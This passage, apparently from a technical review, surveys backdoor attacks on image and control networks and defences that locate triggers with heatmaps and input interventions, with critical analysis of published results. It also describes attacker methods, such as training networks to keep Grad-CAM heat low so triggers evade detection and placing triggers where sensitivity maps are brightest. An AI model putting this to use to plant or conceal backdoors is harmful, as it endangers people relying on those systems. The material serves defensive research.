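Confidence is an indirect measure, since the algorithm does not check whether the predicted label is correct. If the network were confident but wrong about the noisy pictures, a large region would look small. An attacker who controls training could also make the network assign the target label to the inert pattern. Chou and colleagues reply that the defender can choose the pattern after training and check that the network responds weakly to it.

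The two numbers give each suspect picture's position on a plot. Triggers end up near the top right, with many changed labels and high confidence under noise. Chou and colleagues plot the same two numbers for clean pictures, fit a curve along the outer edge of those points, and measure the average distance from the curve to the clean points beyond it. They flag a suspect picture if it lies beyond the curve by more than that distance.

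### SentiNet's results in 2018

Chou and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 96.22%, which is the share of attacked pictures that the method flagged, and an average true negative rate of 95.36%, the share of clean pictures it let through. These are the plain averages of five results:

| Network | Attack | True positives | True negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, faces | Trojan trigger, tested with random noise | 99.2% | 99.8% |
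| VGG-16, faces | Trojan trigger, tested with a chequered pattern | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, road signs | Backdoor from poisoned training data | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |

In the trojan attack, the attacker starts from a trained network, computes a pattern that excites certain neurons, and adjusts the weights to strengthen the response. The averages count this attack twice, and the two rows with adversarial patches involve no backdoor. Only one row tests a backdoor from poisoned training data, and it has the worst result. The trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign. SentiNet flagged 114 of the 134 signs on which the flower had changed the label, and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this result to coarse heatmaps, which had 12 by 12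 cells compared with 16 by 16 for the face network, and which probably made the candidate regions include unrelated parts of the sign.

A more realistic test, not included in the averages, used a video of a banana with a printed adversarial patch beside it. The method flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and passed 90.2% of those without it.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they come from convolutional networks of the VGG-16 generation, and the method depends on Grad-CAM, which does not suit vision transformers. Chou and colleagues also considered the method too slow for self-driving cars, estimating a delay of 2.5 seconds per picture, most of it for selective search.

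They also tested attackers who know about the defence. They computed adversarial patches to fool the classifier while keeping the Grad-CAM heat low, varying the weight on each goal. With the best weighting, patches achieved both goals only about 10% of the time. The attacker in that test could change only the patch, whereas someone who trains the network can also change how it responds to the patch.

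### Removing the region and repainting it

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) keep the heatmap in *Februus* but drop the paste test. They point out that a self-driving car cannot just reject a suspicious road sign, because it has to act on the sign either way, so their system treats every picture as if it had a trigger. It computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, scales it from 0 to 1, and covers the parts of the picture where the map exceeds a threshold with a neutral colour. A second network then fills in the covered parts, and the classifier labels the repaired picture.

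The repainting is necessary because leaving the hole unfilled reduced accuracy by as much as 10%. The repainting network learns from unlabelled clean pictures with holes of random size in random places. It trains against two other networks that learn to distinguish its output from real pictures, one using the whole picture and the other using the filled patch.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part, because a threshold that is too high leaves some of the trigger in the picture, and one that is too low removes the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Doan and colleagues remove as large a region as they can while keeping the accuracy loss on held-out test pictures below 2%, which led to thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the dataset.

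On four datasets, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.07 to 1.65 percentage points. A trigger covering a quarter of a traffic sign succeeded 1.93% of the time after the repair, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because so much of the sign had to be repainted. The whole procedure took at most 30 milliseconds per picture.

Doan and colleagues also considered an attacker who controls the training, by training backdoored networks with a penalty for Grad-CAM heat on poisoned pictures. A weak penalty hardly affected trigger removal. A strong one reduced accuracy and attack success, and brought the network's average confidence below 20%, which a defender could notice.

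The results were much less consistent when Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, ran Februus on three other backdoored networks. It left attack success rates of 0.49%, 3.48% and 92.83%. The researchers attribute the last rate to a fairly large trigger that the highlighted region did not fully cover, so the uncovered part still worked. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell sharply, from 99.97% to 77.02% on traffic signs. Zhou and colleagues had less reason to make Februus perform well, because it competes with their own method. But the weakness they describe is plausible, since a threshold tuned on clean pictures may be wrong for a trigger the defender has never seen.

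### Searching inside the highlighted region

Zhou and colleagues use the heatmap only as a rough guide. They draw a rectangle around the area where the Grad-CAM map exceeds 0.7, enlarge it, and search inside it for a smaller rectangle u with the highest score on

fitness(u) = 1000·flag(u) + 1000·flips(u) − s(u)²/S

Here flag is 1 if filling the rectangle with the picture's average colour changes the label, and 0 otherwise. The value of flips is the share of ten clean pictures that receive the suspect label when the rectangle's content is pasted onto them. The last term penalises larger rectangles, where s is the area of the rectangle and S is the area of the whole picture, both in pixels.

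For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, S = 50,176, and a rectangle of 40 by 40 pixels has a penalty of 1,600²/50,176, or about 51. If covering the rectangle changes the label and pasting it changes the labels of nine of the ten clean pictures, its score is 1,000 + 900 − 51 = 1,849. A rectangle larger than about 20% of the picture scores below zero even if it passes both tests perfectly. The penalty therefore helps the inert pattern rule out large regions that change labels merely by covering things. The penalty is much weaker for small pictures. At 32 by 32 pixels, a rectangle the size of the whole picture has a penalty of only 1,024 and could still score 976.

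The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates by combining them. It starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by four numbers for its corner, height and width. To create a new candidate, it takes an existing rectangle, adds 0.3 times the difference between two others, and restores about half of the four numbers to their old values. It then keeps the better of the old and new rectangles. The search runs for up to 100 rounds, though one that Zhou and colleagues show finished after 11. Each candidate takes 11 runs of the network, so a full search can take as many as 44,000. Zhou and colleagues then paste the winning rectangle onto clean pictures and classify the input as triggered if more than half of the pictures change to the input's label.

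On the three networks where they had tested Februus, this reduced attack success to 0%, 0% and 0.72%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.75 percentage points. When each picture contained three copies of the trigger, attack success was 0%, but with Februus it was 50.9% because Grad-CAM did not always highlight all the copies at once. Zhou and colleagues note that the search does not need Grad-CAM, which only makes it faster.

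### Averaging heatmaps over many pictures

A heatmap of a single picture also picks up peculiarities of that picture. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tries to remove them by averaging heatmaps across pictures. It assumes that the defender has test pictures with known correct labels, a few of which contain the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know which ones, because a backdoored network labels most clean pictures correctly, so the mislabelled ones are likely to contain the trigger.

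They look for combinations of neuron values, in the last hidden layer before the output, that occur when the network mislabels a picture. For the pictures that match such a pattern, they average the maps from GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They average the maps of correctly labelled pictures too, scale both averages to add up to 1, and subtract:

Δ_i = H_i(mislabelled) − H_i(correct)

If the bottom right corner holds 60% of the heat in the first average and 10% in the second, its Δ is 0.5. The centre, which usually contains the object, might hold 20% and 70%, for a Δ of −0.5. The program stores the pixels with the highest Δ as a mask. When a new picture matches the neuron pattern, the program sets those pixels to zero and classifies the picture again.

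The heatmaps are therefore used only to repair the picture, not to detect the trigger. Averaging them works best when the trigger stays in one place, like the white square at the bottom right in these experiments. If the square changed position between pictures, its heat would be spread thinly over the average map, and the stored mask would fail to cover it in most pictures.

When trained on 1,250 triggered digits mixed with 5,000 clean ones, the method restored the correct label for 85.76% of new triggered digits. With only 50 triggered digits, this fell to 30.99%. For traffic signs, the rate was 93.54% with the larger share of triggered pictures and 70.64% with the smaller. Against a trigger that makes the whole picture look like a sunset, the neuron patterns flagged 88.26% of triggered pictures, but masking pixels repaired only 4.6%.

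### Pasting without a heatmap

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) does not use a heatmap. The defender sees only the network's output labels and has 30 clean pictures. Because the defender doesn't know where the trigger is, the method always cuts out the centre of the picture, in 16 sizes from 10% to 90% of the picture's height.

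The method pastes the centre of the suspect picture into each clean picture and records what share of the clean pictures take on the suspect label and what share keep their own. It then pastes the centre of each clean picture into the suspect one and records how often the suspect label survives and how often the clean picture's label replaces it. The second test catches triggers near the edge. A trigger in the corner is missing from the centre pasted in the first test, so the clean pictures mostly keep their labels. In the second test, the trigger stays in place and keeps forcing the target label.

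A fifth measure is how often the label stays the same when random noise of 16 different strengths is added to the whole suspect picture. Testing one picture takes 1,440 runs of the network, 480 for each of the two directions of pasting and 480 for the noise. Outlier detectors then compare the results with those for the 30 clean pictures.

Fu and colleagues tested 15 backdoors and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method's AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.992. The noise measure was essential for some triggers. Without it, pasting regions barely detected the warp of a WaNet backdoor on small photographs, and the AUROC fell to 0.508.

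A defender can therefore detect many triggers without a heatmap. But this method only flags a picture as suspicious, without showing where the trigger is. A defender who wants to inspect the trigger, remove it from the picture or use it to retrain the network still has to locate it, with a heatmap or a search like that of Zhou and colleagues.

### What a positive test establishes

In SentiNet and in the evolutionary search, the heatmap narrows down where to look, and an intervention on the input tests the region. This is sensible because the heatmap is an estimate based on derivatives at one picture and may be wrong in all the ways described earlier, while the intervention measures an actual change in the output. If adding a small region to 100 unrelated pictures makes the model classify 96 of them as "A.J. Buckley", it no longer matters whether the Grad-CAM heatmap was reliable.

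Covering a region tests whether the picture's label depends on it, while pasting the region onto other pictures tests whether it is enough to force the label there. If a picture contains two copies of a trigger, for example, covering one leaves the label unchanged, but pasting either one onto a clean picture forces the target label.

The opposite can happen if a trigger works only on certain classes. Doan and colleagues trained a backdoor for 50 of the 170 people in a face dataset. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those 50 people and on at most 17.7% of pictures of the other 120. If a defender pasted it onto an equal number of pictures of each person, the prediction would change for no more than about 41% of them, which is below the 50% that Zhou and colleagues require. Februus does not use a paste test, but the attack still succeeded 15.24% of the time after its repair.

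A positive paste test also doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. SentiNet flags adversarial patches on networks that nobody has tampered with, and the "natural trojans" that Reese and colleagues describe could presumably test positive too. Chou and colleagues mention that a large picture of a real toaster can force the label "toaster" just as a malicious patch does, and they ask what should then count as an attack.

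A negative result is weaker evidence, because the region with the trigger may never have been tested. SentiNet relies on the trigger being one small, contiguous patch that works on many pictures, and on the heatmap highlighting it. Blended, sample-specific and warped triggers do not meet these assumptions. Chou and colleagues found that adversarial patches larger than 35% of the picture could fall below the detection curve and still succeed 90% of the time. Separate patches are less of a problem if each works by itself; SentiNet found both of two adversarial patches in 97.4% of cases.

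### Detection in newer kinds of model

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely studies other kinds of network, and often replaces Grad-CAM but still intervenes on the input. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) studies networks that draw boxes around objects. A trigger may make such a network miss an object entirely. The method slides a small picture of an easily recognised object across the suspect image and records the network's confidence in that object at each position, which produces a rough heatmap made entirely from interventions. In one example, confidence is high near the edges and falls sharply close to a trigger in the centre, but the network detects objects normally again when the added object completely covers the trigger.

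*BackdoorIDS* (2026) reports that, in networks that use attention, an active trigger draws almost all of the attention. The method covers more and more patches of the picture and tracks the embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the picture. The embedding of a triggered picture hardly changes while the trigger is intact, then jumps when the covering breaks the trigger. The jump is direct evidence that something in the picture had been controlling the embedding, and the test doesn't require a guess about the trigger's location.

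*TCAP* (2026), which is about models that take both pictures and text, describes SentiNet as a classic defence for convolutional networks that relies on triggers appearing as localised regions of high intensity. It raises a similar objection to BYE, a 2025 method that looks for unusually concentrated attention, because a trigger need not concentrate attention in one part of the picture. TCAP instead examines how the model divides its attention among different functions.

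*DetectViT* (2026) also uses attention weights. It computes two scores from them and flags a picture if either exceeds its threshold. Its tests include both patches and a blended trigger. It does not query the model for labels on altered pictures, so it avoids the extra computation of pasting and covering. But this also means a high score shows only that the attention is unusual. A defender would still have to change the picture to find out whether a particular region controls the output.

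## Looking for a trigger when only clean inputs are available

Someone checking a network before use usually has only clean pictures. The tests for suspect inputs don't help here because there is no trigger to cut out, cover or paste. An ordinary heatmap also describes one picture at a time, whereas a backdoor should affect nearly every picture.

On a clean picture, the input gradient can be high at a dark corner pixel that would become part of a trigger if it were brighter. Occlusion misses this because it measures only what the picture already contains. In the two-cell example, a clean picture has a = b = 0. If either cell suffices, f = min(1, a + b) has a gradient of 1 for both cells, so the map marks the trigger's position. If both cells are needed, f = max(0, a + b − 1) is flat at a = b = 0 and the map shows nothing. On the triggered picture, the results were reversed. A gradient map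 of a clean picture can therefore reveal a backdoor that starts to respond to a small part of its trigger, but it may miss one that needs the whole pattern.

The defender doesn't know the target label either, but can repeat the same measurement for every label and look for a label whose result stands out.

### Neural Cleanse, a search without heatmaps

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), look for the smallest patch that makes the network assign a given label to every clean picture. They use the stamping formula, but treat the mask M and the pattern Δ as unknowns, and minimise

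loss(y, f(x')) + λ · Σ |M_ij|

over the clean pictures, where y is the label under test and x' is the stamped picture. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in y, and the sum keeps the mask small. They adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures change to y. For an ordinary label, the patch usually has to be large, because it must override whatever else is in the picture. For the target label, a patch the size of the attacker's trigger is enough.

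To find labels with unusually small masks, Wang and colleagues measure how far each label's mask size is from the median size. They then divide each distance by 1.4826 times the median distance (the MAD) to get the label's anomaly index. Suppose five labels have masks of size 90, 95, 100, 110 and 20. The median is 95, the distances are 5, 0, 5, 15 and 75, and the MAD is 5. The last label has an index of 75/7.4, or about 10. The label with size 110 has an index just above the threshold of 2, but Wang and colleagues don't flag it because only small masks are suspicious.

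All six backdoored networks in the main experiment had an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same networks stayed below 2. The method also flagged labels that nobody had attacked, including 23 in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 labels and one in another backdoored network. The patches it found were in the same place as the real trigger in four networks but not in the other two, since more than one pattern can activate a backdoor. Searching the network with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a version that dropped unpromising labels early.

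### NeuronInspect's maps and scores

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) replaces the search with heatmaps. For each picture in a clean set, it computes one map for every label, including labels unrelated to the picture. For a classifier that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign, a photograph of a stop sign gets 43 maps.

Each map is a gradient of the label's logit instead of its probability, since the probability also depends on the other labels' logits. Much as in guided backpropagation, the method discards negative gradients during the backward pass to focus on changes that would raise the label's score. This is risky when comparing labels, because guided maps for different labels can be nearly identical.

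Huang and colleagues expect the target label's maps to highlight a small, compact area that stays the same from picture to picture. They calculate three scores for the maps M of each label:

```
sparseness     Σ |M_ij|
smoothness     Σ |(Laplacian of M)_ij|
persistence    number of ones in T(M1) XOR T(M2) XOR ... XOR T(Mk)
```

The paper's sparseness score is the total heat in a map, and its outlier test looks for unusually low scores. So when the paper says the target's map should be the "least sparse", it means the map should have the lowest total heat. A map with one small hot spot fits that description, although it would ordinarily be called the sparsest.

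Low total heat doesn't guarantee a small area, though. Four pixels with a heat of 1 have the same total as 400 pixels with a heat of 0.01. A label whose logit barely changes with the input would also have low total heat, unless the maps are first rescaled to a common maximum.

The Laplacian compares each pixel with its neighbours. A common version adds up the four adjacent values and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. On a map that is zero elsewhere, four hot pixels in a two-by-two block give a smoothness score of 16, while four separate ones give 32, so the compact spot scores lower. A map with faint, even values throughout would also score low.

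In the persistence score, T uses a threshold to turn each map into zeros and ones, and XOR gives 1 where two maps differ. With two pictures, the score is the number of pixels that are hot in exactly one map. The formula works less well with more than two pictures, because a chain of XORs gives 1 wherever an odd number of maps are hot. With three pictures, a pixel that is hot in all three maps adds 1 to the score, while one that is hot in only two adds nothing. Comparing the maps in pairs would avoid this.

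The final score is a weighted sum of the three. Huang and colleagues used weights, in the order listed above, of 0.1, 1 and 1 for handwritten digits and 1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs. They then applied nearly the same outlier rule as Neural Cleanse, with the same threshold of 2.

### How NeuronInspect compares with Neural Cleanse

On MNIST, NeuronInspect identified the target label for square triggers from one to four pixels wide, with anomaly indices from 3.64 to 6.67, compared with 1.77 for a clean network.

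For traffic signs, Huang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored networks, using two trigger patterns in two positions and five sizes. Each row below covers four networks:

| Trigger size in pixels | NeuronInspect flagged only the target | Neural Cleanse flagged only the target | Other Neural Cleanse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 4 | 3 | One network: target and a wrong label |
| 8×8 | 4 | 4 | None |
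| 10×10 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 12×12 | 4 | 0 | One network: target and a wrong label; two: wrong labels only; one: nothing flagged |
| 14×14 | 4 | 0 | Four networks: nothing flagged |

Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes, so it has trouble with large triggers, which need masks about as large as those for ordinary labels. NeuronInspect doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger, and it was about ten times faster, taking 54 seconds per traffic-sign network instead of 557. The speed advantage matters less now, since Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm, a later search method that concentrates on the most promising labels, reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier searches.

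Wang and colleagues report better results with their own method, which failed to find traffic-sign triggers only when they were larger than 14×14 pixels. The results may differ because the two groups trained backdoors of different strength: Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training pictures, compared with 1% in the NeuronInspect experiments.

Huang and colleagues also tried a translucent trigger that covered the whole picture at 10% strength. NeuronInspect identified the target with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse gave 1.44. This is surprising for a method designed around small hot spots, but the result comes from a single network, and 2.24 is only slightly above the threshold.

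Another test suggests that most of the useful information comes from persistence. On a traffic-sign network where the combined score gave an index of 4.03, sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone 1.36, so neither would have found the backdoor. Persistence alone gave 2.9, but it flagged two clean labels along with the target. This fits the idea that a backdoor response doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. The weight given to each measure therefore matters, and someone with a new dataset would need a way to choose the weights without knowing the backdoor in advance.

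Huang and colleagues report only one clean network per dataset, so their experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. The clean traffic-sign network had an index of 1.34. If scores were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of labels would fall below the threshold by chance, and 63% of clean networks with 43 labels would have at least one such label. Real scores may not meet these assumptions, and none of Wang and colleagues' clean networks were flagged. But *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the same threshold sometimes gave Neural Cleanse very high false positive rates.

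### One map per class

In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) build a single image for each label that shows what the network associates with it in general. This image, which they call an input-agnostic map, is a colour picture of patterns, whereas a heatmap scores the pixels of an existing picture.

The procedure starts with a black image ν. In each of 650 rounds, it draws 128 pictures, subtracts ν from each, and averages the gradients of the network's error, J, for the chosen label y:

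g = (1/128) · Σ ∂J(x − ν, y)/∂x

Averaging tends to cancel effects peculiar to individual pictures and keep changes that favour y on most of them. The procedure combines g with the gradients of earlier rounds to get a step. It tries adding the step to ν and subtracting it, and keeps whichever version leads the network to favour y more across the 128 pictures. It then limits the overall strength of ν:

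ν ← ν · min(1, 30/‖ν‖₂)

Here ‖ν‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without this limit, a few very strong pixels could produce the entire effect, and the image would not show a recognisable shape. Another 150 rounds use the network's convolutional layers to remove noise, and the whole cycle runs twice.

Like Neural Cleanse, Akhtar and Jalwana look for one pattern that pushes many pictures towards the same label, but they limit the pattern's strength, while Neural Cleanse limits its area.

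They tested the idea on three backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. In one, a Nike logo made the network label any picture "castle", and the map for "castle" showed traces of the logo. The maps for the other two target labels also showed traces of their triggers.

These demonstrations do not include a detection rate or false alarm rate. Someone has to look at each map and decide whether a shape belongs there, which is easy for a Nike logo on a castle but would be harder for a small patch of coloured noise. A VGG-16 map took about 19 minutes, so maps for all 1,000 ImageNet labels would take about 13 days on the same graphics card. Akhtar and Jalwana note that they did not study invisible triggers.

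### Comparing the values across networks

Other detectors compare the suspect network with networks already known to be clean or backdoored. *TrojanInterpret* (Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues, 2023) used networks from a backdoor detection competition, trained on MNIST, traffic signs and two other sets of small photographs. Half of the networks had a backdoor, with either a patch or a blended trigger.

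One method starts with clean pictures and adds copies altered to raise or lower the network's output as much as possible. It stamps random patterns on all of them, because this made networks with backdoors easier to tell from those without. The pictures are no longer strictly clean, but the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. For each network, the method computes gradient maps and counts how often different heat values occur, both over the whole map and among the highest values. A classifier trained on these counts predicts whether a network has a backdoor.

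The average AUROC was 0.84 for networks with blended triggers and 0.57, little better than guessing, for those with patches. Pilipenko and colleagues explain that a patch affects too small an area to change the overall statistics. Counting values also discards their positions, so this method cannot use the compact, stable hot spot that NeuronInspect looks for.

The accuracy figures for blended triggers look better, averaging 0.96, but they are hard to reconcile with the AUROC. On CIFAR-10, one of the photograph sets, the reported accuracy is 0.98 and the AUROC is 0.80. If one network in three has a backdoor, an accuracy of 0.98 implies an AUROC of at least 0.94 when both are computed from the same scores.

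Reese and colleagues describe a more successful use of gradients on clean inputs, for agents that learn to move through a simulated world containing lava. In their example, a normal agent's map had negative scores that discouraged it from entering the lava, and a backdoored agent's map had none. A classifier trained on these gradients from agents known to be clean or backdoored reached an AUROC of 99%, and 98% in a modified world without further tuning. Like TrojanInterpret, the method requires a collection of labelled models, which someone checking a single downloaded network may not have.

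### What an unusual label can mean

NeuronInspect flags a label when the network's response to some part of the picture is unusually similar across inputs. An attacker could have caused that similarity, but it could also come from a natural trojan, which *Training with More Confidence* (2022) traces to a strong pattern in clean training data that is associated with one label. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives an example of a patch that works as a trigger in an unpoisoned VGG-16 network.

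Such natural triggers can cause many false alarms. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In another clean network, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels caused a hummingbird to be classified as a junco, another bird. Some natural triggers are pictures of the target class, such as the airplane-like pattern in *Pick your Poison* (2023) that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for the label "airplane".

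EX-RAY tries to separate the two kinds by comparing sets of neurons. For two classes, such as hummingbirds and juncos, it finds the smallest set of neurons in a late layer for which swapping the values between the classes also swaps the labels. It then does the same for hummingbirds with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably uses the ordinary difference between the birds. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

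A trigger's strength may also help show whether it was planted. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment that optimised patches on clean and backdoored traffic-sign networks. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's labels, success rates were similar on both kinds of network. None of the remaining patches of the same form as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers succeeded nearly 100% of the time. However, *Pick your Poison* found a reconstructed trigger with near-perfect success for a class that nobody had poisoned, so a high success rate does not always mean that a trigger was planted.

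NeuronInspect by itself provides neither kind of evidence, because it flags a label without producing a trigger. A defender could use it as a quick first check and then run a trigger search only on the flagged labels. At the speeds Huang and colleagues measured, searching one traffic-sign label would take about 13 seconds. The defender could then run the paste test with the resulting patch on clean pictures not used in the search.

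## Whether heatmaps predict where a trigger works best

NeuronInspect uses clean pictures to look for a backdoor already in the network. Even before an attack, a heatmap might predict where a trigger would work best.

### Sensitivity, success and saliency

Papers on this subject use the word "heatmap" for three different things. A sensitivity map is a gradient or Grad-CAM map of a model on clean inputs, and it describes the model in its current state. A success map shows the attack success rate when the trigger is placed at each position in the test pictures, measured on a model that already has a backdoor. An image saliency map is computed from the picture alone, without a model, and is bright where something stands out from its surroundings, such as a bird against the sky.

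Anyone can compute a sensitivity map or a saliency map before poisoning any data. Testing whether these maps predict the best position for training a trigger would require a separate network for every position, because a success map only shows where one trigger still works after training. A 3-by-3-pixel trigger fits into a 32-by-32-pixel image in 900 positions, so the full map would take 900 trained networks. Researchers therefore compare a few positions, or a few ways of choosing them.

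### Moving a trigger after training

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, made a success map for a black and grey square of three by three pixels. They trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with the square in the bottom right corner of the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the square was in the same corner at test time, but moving it by two or three pixels, less than 10% of the picture's size, reduced success to below 50%. The bright spot in this map is where the trigger was during training, so training with the square in another corner would presumably have moved it.

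A study of chest X-rays seems to contradict this. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise 14 diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. They put a small black square on 40% of the training images, either always in the centre or in a random place on each image. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.9 on an X-ray without that disease. The highest success rate during training was 99.8% with the fixed position and 99.1% with random ones, both with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over four training runs. A control on clean data reached 26.8%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. The measure is therefore noisy, but the triggers clearly had an effect.

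Both results can be true because the networks learned from different data. If the square is always in the same corner, a network can fit the data by responding to the square only there. If the position varies, the network has to respond to the square in any position. Convolutional networks can learn either rule, because their early layers detect the same pattern everywhere but later layers can give weight to one position only.

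Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that flipping the test pictures from left to right reduced the success of an ordinary corner trigger on a VGG-19 network from 100% to 1.1%. In the same experiment, success stayed at 100% when they had randomly flipped and shrunk the poisoned pictures during training.

These experiments don't show that one position is better than another for training. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) compared six placements in models that describe pictures in words: the four corners, the centre and random placement. The attack remained effective with all six, and random placement succeeded 99.1% of the time in one test. When success is this high everywhere, even a perfect prediction of the best position would help little, so a fair test of heatmaps needs a task on which attacks often fail.

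### What poisoned examples change

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a clean model's sensitivity predicts what it would learn from poisoned data. Take a simple model that adds up weighted pixel values, f = Σ w_i x_i, and converts the total to a probability p for the target label with the usual logistic function. Its sensitivity to pixel i is w_i. One step of training changes that weight as follows, where η is the size of the step:

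```
poisoned picture, labelled as target:    change in w_i = η · (1 − p) · x'_i
clean picture of another class:          change in w_i = −η · p · x_i
```

Suppose η = 0.1, p is close to 0, and the trigger has a white pixel at position i, so x'_i = 1. The weight at that position then rises by about 0.1, whether it started at 0 or 2. The sensitivity map would show a position with weight 0 very differently from one with weight 2, but the model learns equally fast at both.

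A positive weight still helps the attacker, because a white pixel at a position with a weight of 2 raises the target's score by 2 before any poisoning. But training on clean pictures that are bright at that position lowers the weight again. In a corner that is black in every clean picture, x_i = 0, so clean pictures never change the weight and can't undo what poisoning adds to it. This may be part of why Gu and colleagues' corner pixel worked so well on handwritten digits, even though the corner doesn't help tell digits apart.

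Sensitivity maps are more likely to predict where a trigger works best in deep networks. These networks can reuse patterns they have already learned to detect, and a region whose signal hardly reaches the later layers might be a poor place for a trigger. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

### Lane detection

Lane-detection networks help cars find the lines on a road, and attacks on them fail often enough for the trigger's position to matter. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a patch of mud as the trigger for a backdoor meant to make the lanes disappear, rotate or shift sideways in the network's output. For each picture, the researchers used a network already trained on the task to compute a sensitivity map, which showed the absolute gradient of the part of the network's error that matched the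 attack. They put the mud where the map was brightest on the road.

They compared this with random placement on two networks, using CULane, a dataset with about 34,000 test pictures:

| Network | Intended effect on the lanes | Success, random placement | Success, brightest position | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Disappear | 80.97% | 81.65% | 0.68 |
| LaneATT | Rotate | 70.16% | 73.45% | 3.29 |
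| LaneATT | Shift | 68.52% | 74.19% | 5.67 |
| RESA | Disappear | 74.23% | 78.15% | 3.92 |
| RESA | Rotate | 58.26% | 65.15% | 6.89 |
| RESA | Shift | 69.37% | 76.86% | 7.49 |

The map helped in all six comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. However, Liao and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor any measure of spread, so it is unclear how much two networks trained the same way would differ by chance. They also give the average gain for RESA as 6.77 points, but the figures in the table average 6.10.

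For the shift attack on RESA, Liao and colleagues also tried positions chosen with LaneATT's map. The success rate was 71.49%, compared with 76.86% for RESA's own map and 69.37% for random placement. They take this as a sign that some regions are vulnerable in both networks. If so, the overlap is small, since LaneATT's map gained only 2.12 points over random placement, while RESA's own map gained 7.49. A difference of two points could also easily be noise.

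The gain may come from consistent placement rather than from sensitivity itself. Bright positions may be in similar places from one picture to the next, for example beside the lane lines, while random positions are scattered. A network might learn a trigger more easily if it keeps appearing in roughly the same place. Testing the least sensitive positions on the road, and separately an arbitrary position kept the same in every picture, would help to distinguish these explanations.

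Trigger size made a much larger difference. In the shift attack on LaneATT, success fell from 74.19% to 32.15% when the trigger shrank from 40 by 40 pixels to 10 by 10.

Liao and colleagues also defend their method with maps of networks that already have the backdoor. After 100 rounds of training, 47.39% of the heat fell on the trigger region with guided placement and 44.13% with random placement, but clean pictures already had 41.58% there. In any case, such maps show what poisoning has done to a network, so they can't be used to test a prediction made beforehand. The same is true of *SoK* (2023), which compares trigger sizes, positions and colours and uses Grad-CAM to explain the effect of position in attacks that had already succeeded. Nwadike and colleagues also give an example in which adding the square to an X-ray moves the Grad-CAM heat towards it. A middle layer located the square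 more precisely than the last one did, which makes sense for such a simple pattern.

### A control task where the prediction failed

*TrojanTO* (2025) describes backdoors in models that control simulated robots. The model receives a list of numbers describing the robot's current state, along with a record of earlier states and actions, and predicts the next action. The trigger changes three of the numbers, so choosing the trigger's position means choosing which three numbers to change.

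On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with 17 such numbers, the researchers used Grad-CAM to find the three most salient and the three least salient. Both sets produced weaker backdoors than randomly chosen numbers. The researchers also tried another gradient-based measure, found no significant correlation, and concluded that gradients may not be useful for this purpose.

The paper gives no success rates for the comparison with Grad-CAM, but it does give them for several other choices. These are averages of three training runs, with 100 test episodes each:

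| Numbers changed | Success on HalfCheetah | Success on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 91.5% | 88.0% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 43.5% | 4.7% |
| 8, 9, 10 | 48.0% | 56.9% |
| 10, 12, 16 | 0% | 20.0% |
| 1, 10, 14 | 0% | 1.3% |
| All 17 | 0% | 0% |

The Grad-CAM comparison tested only two of the 680 possible sets of three numbers out of 17, one from each end of the ranking. Success varies so much between sets that either could have done badly by chance. The result gives no support to the idea that the most salient inputs are the best ones, but it doesn't prove that salience is irrelevant.

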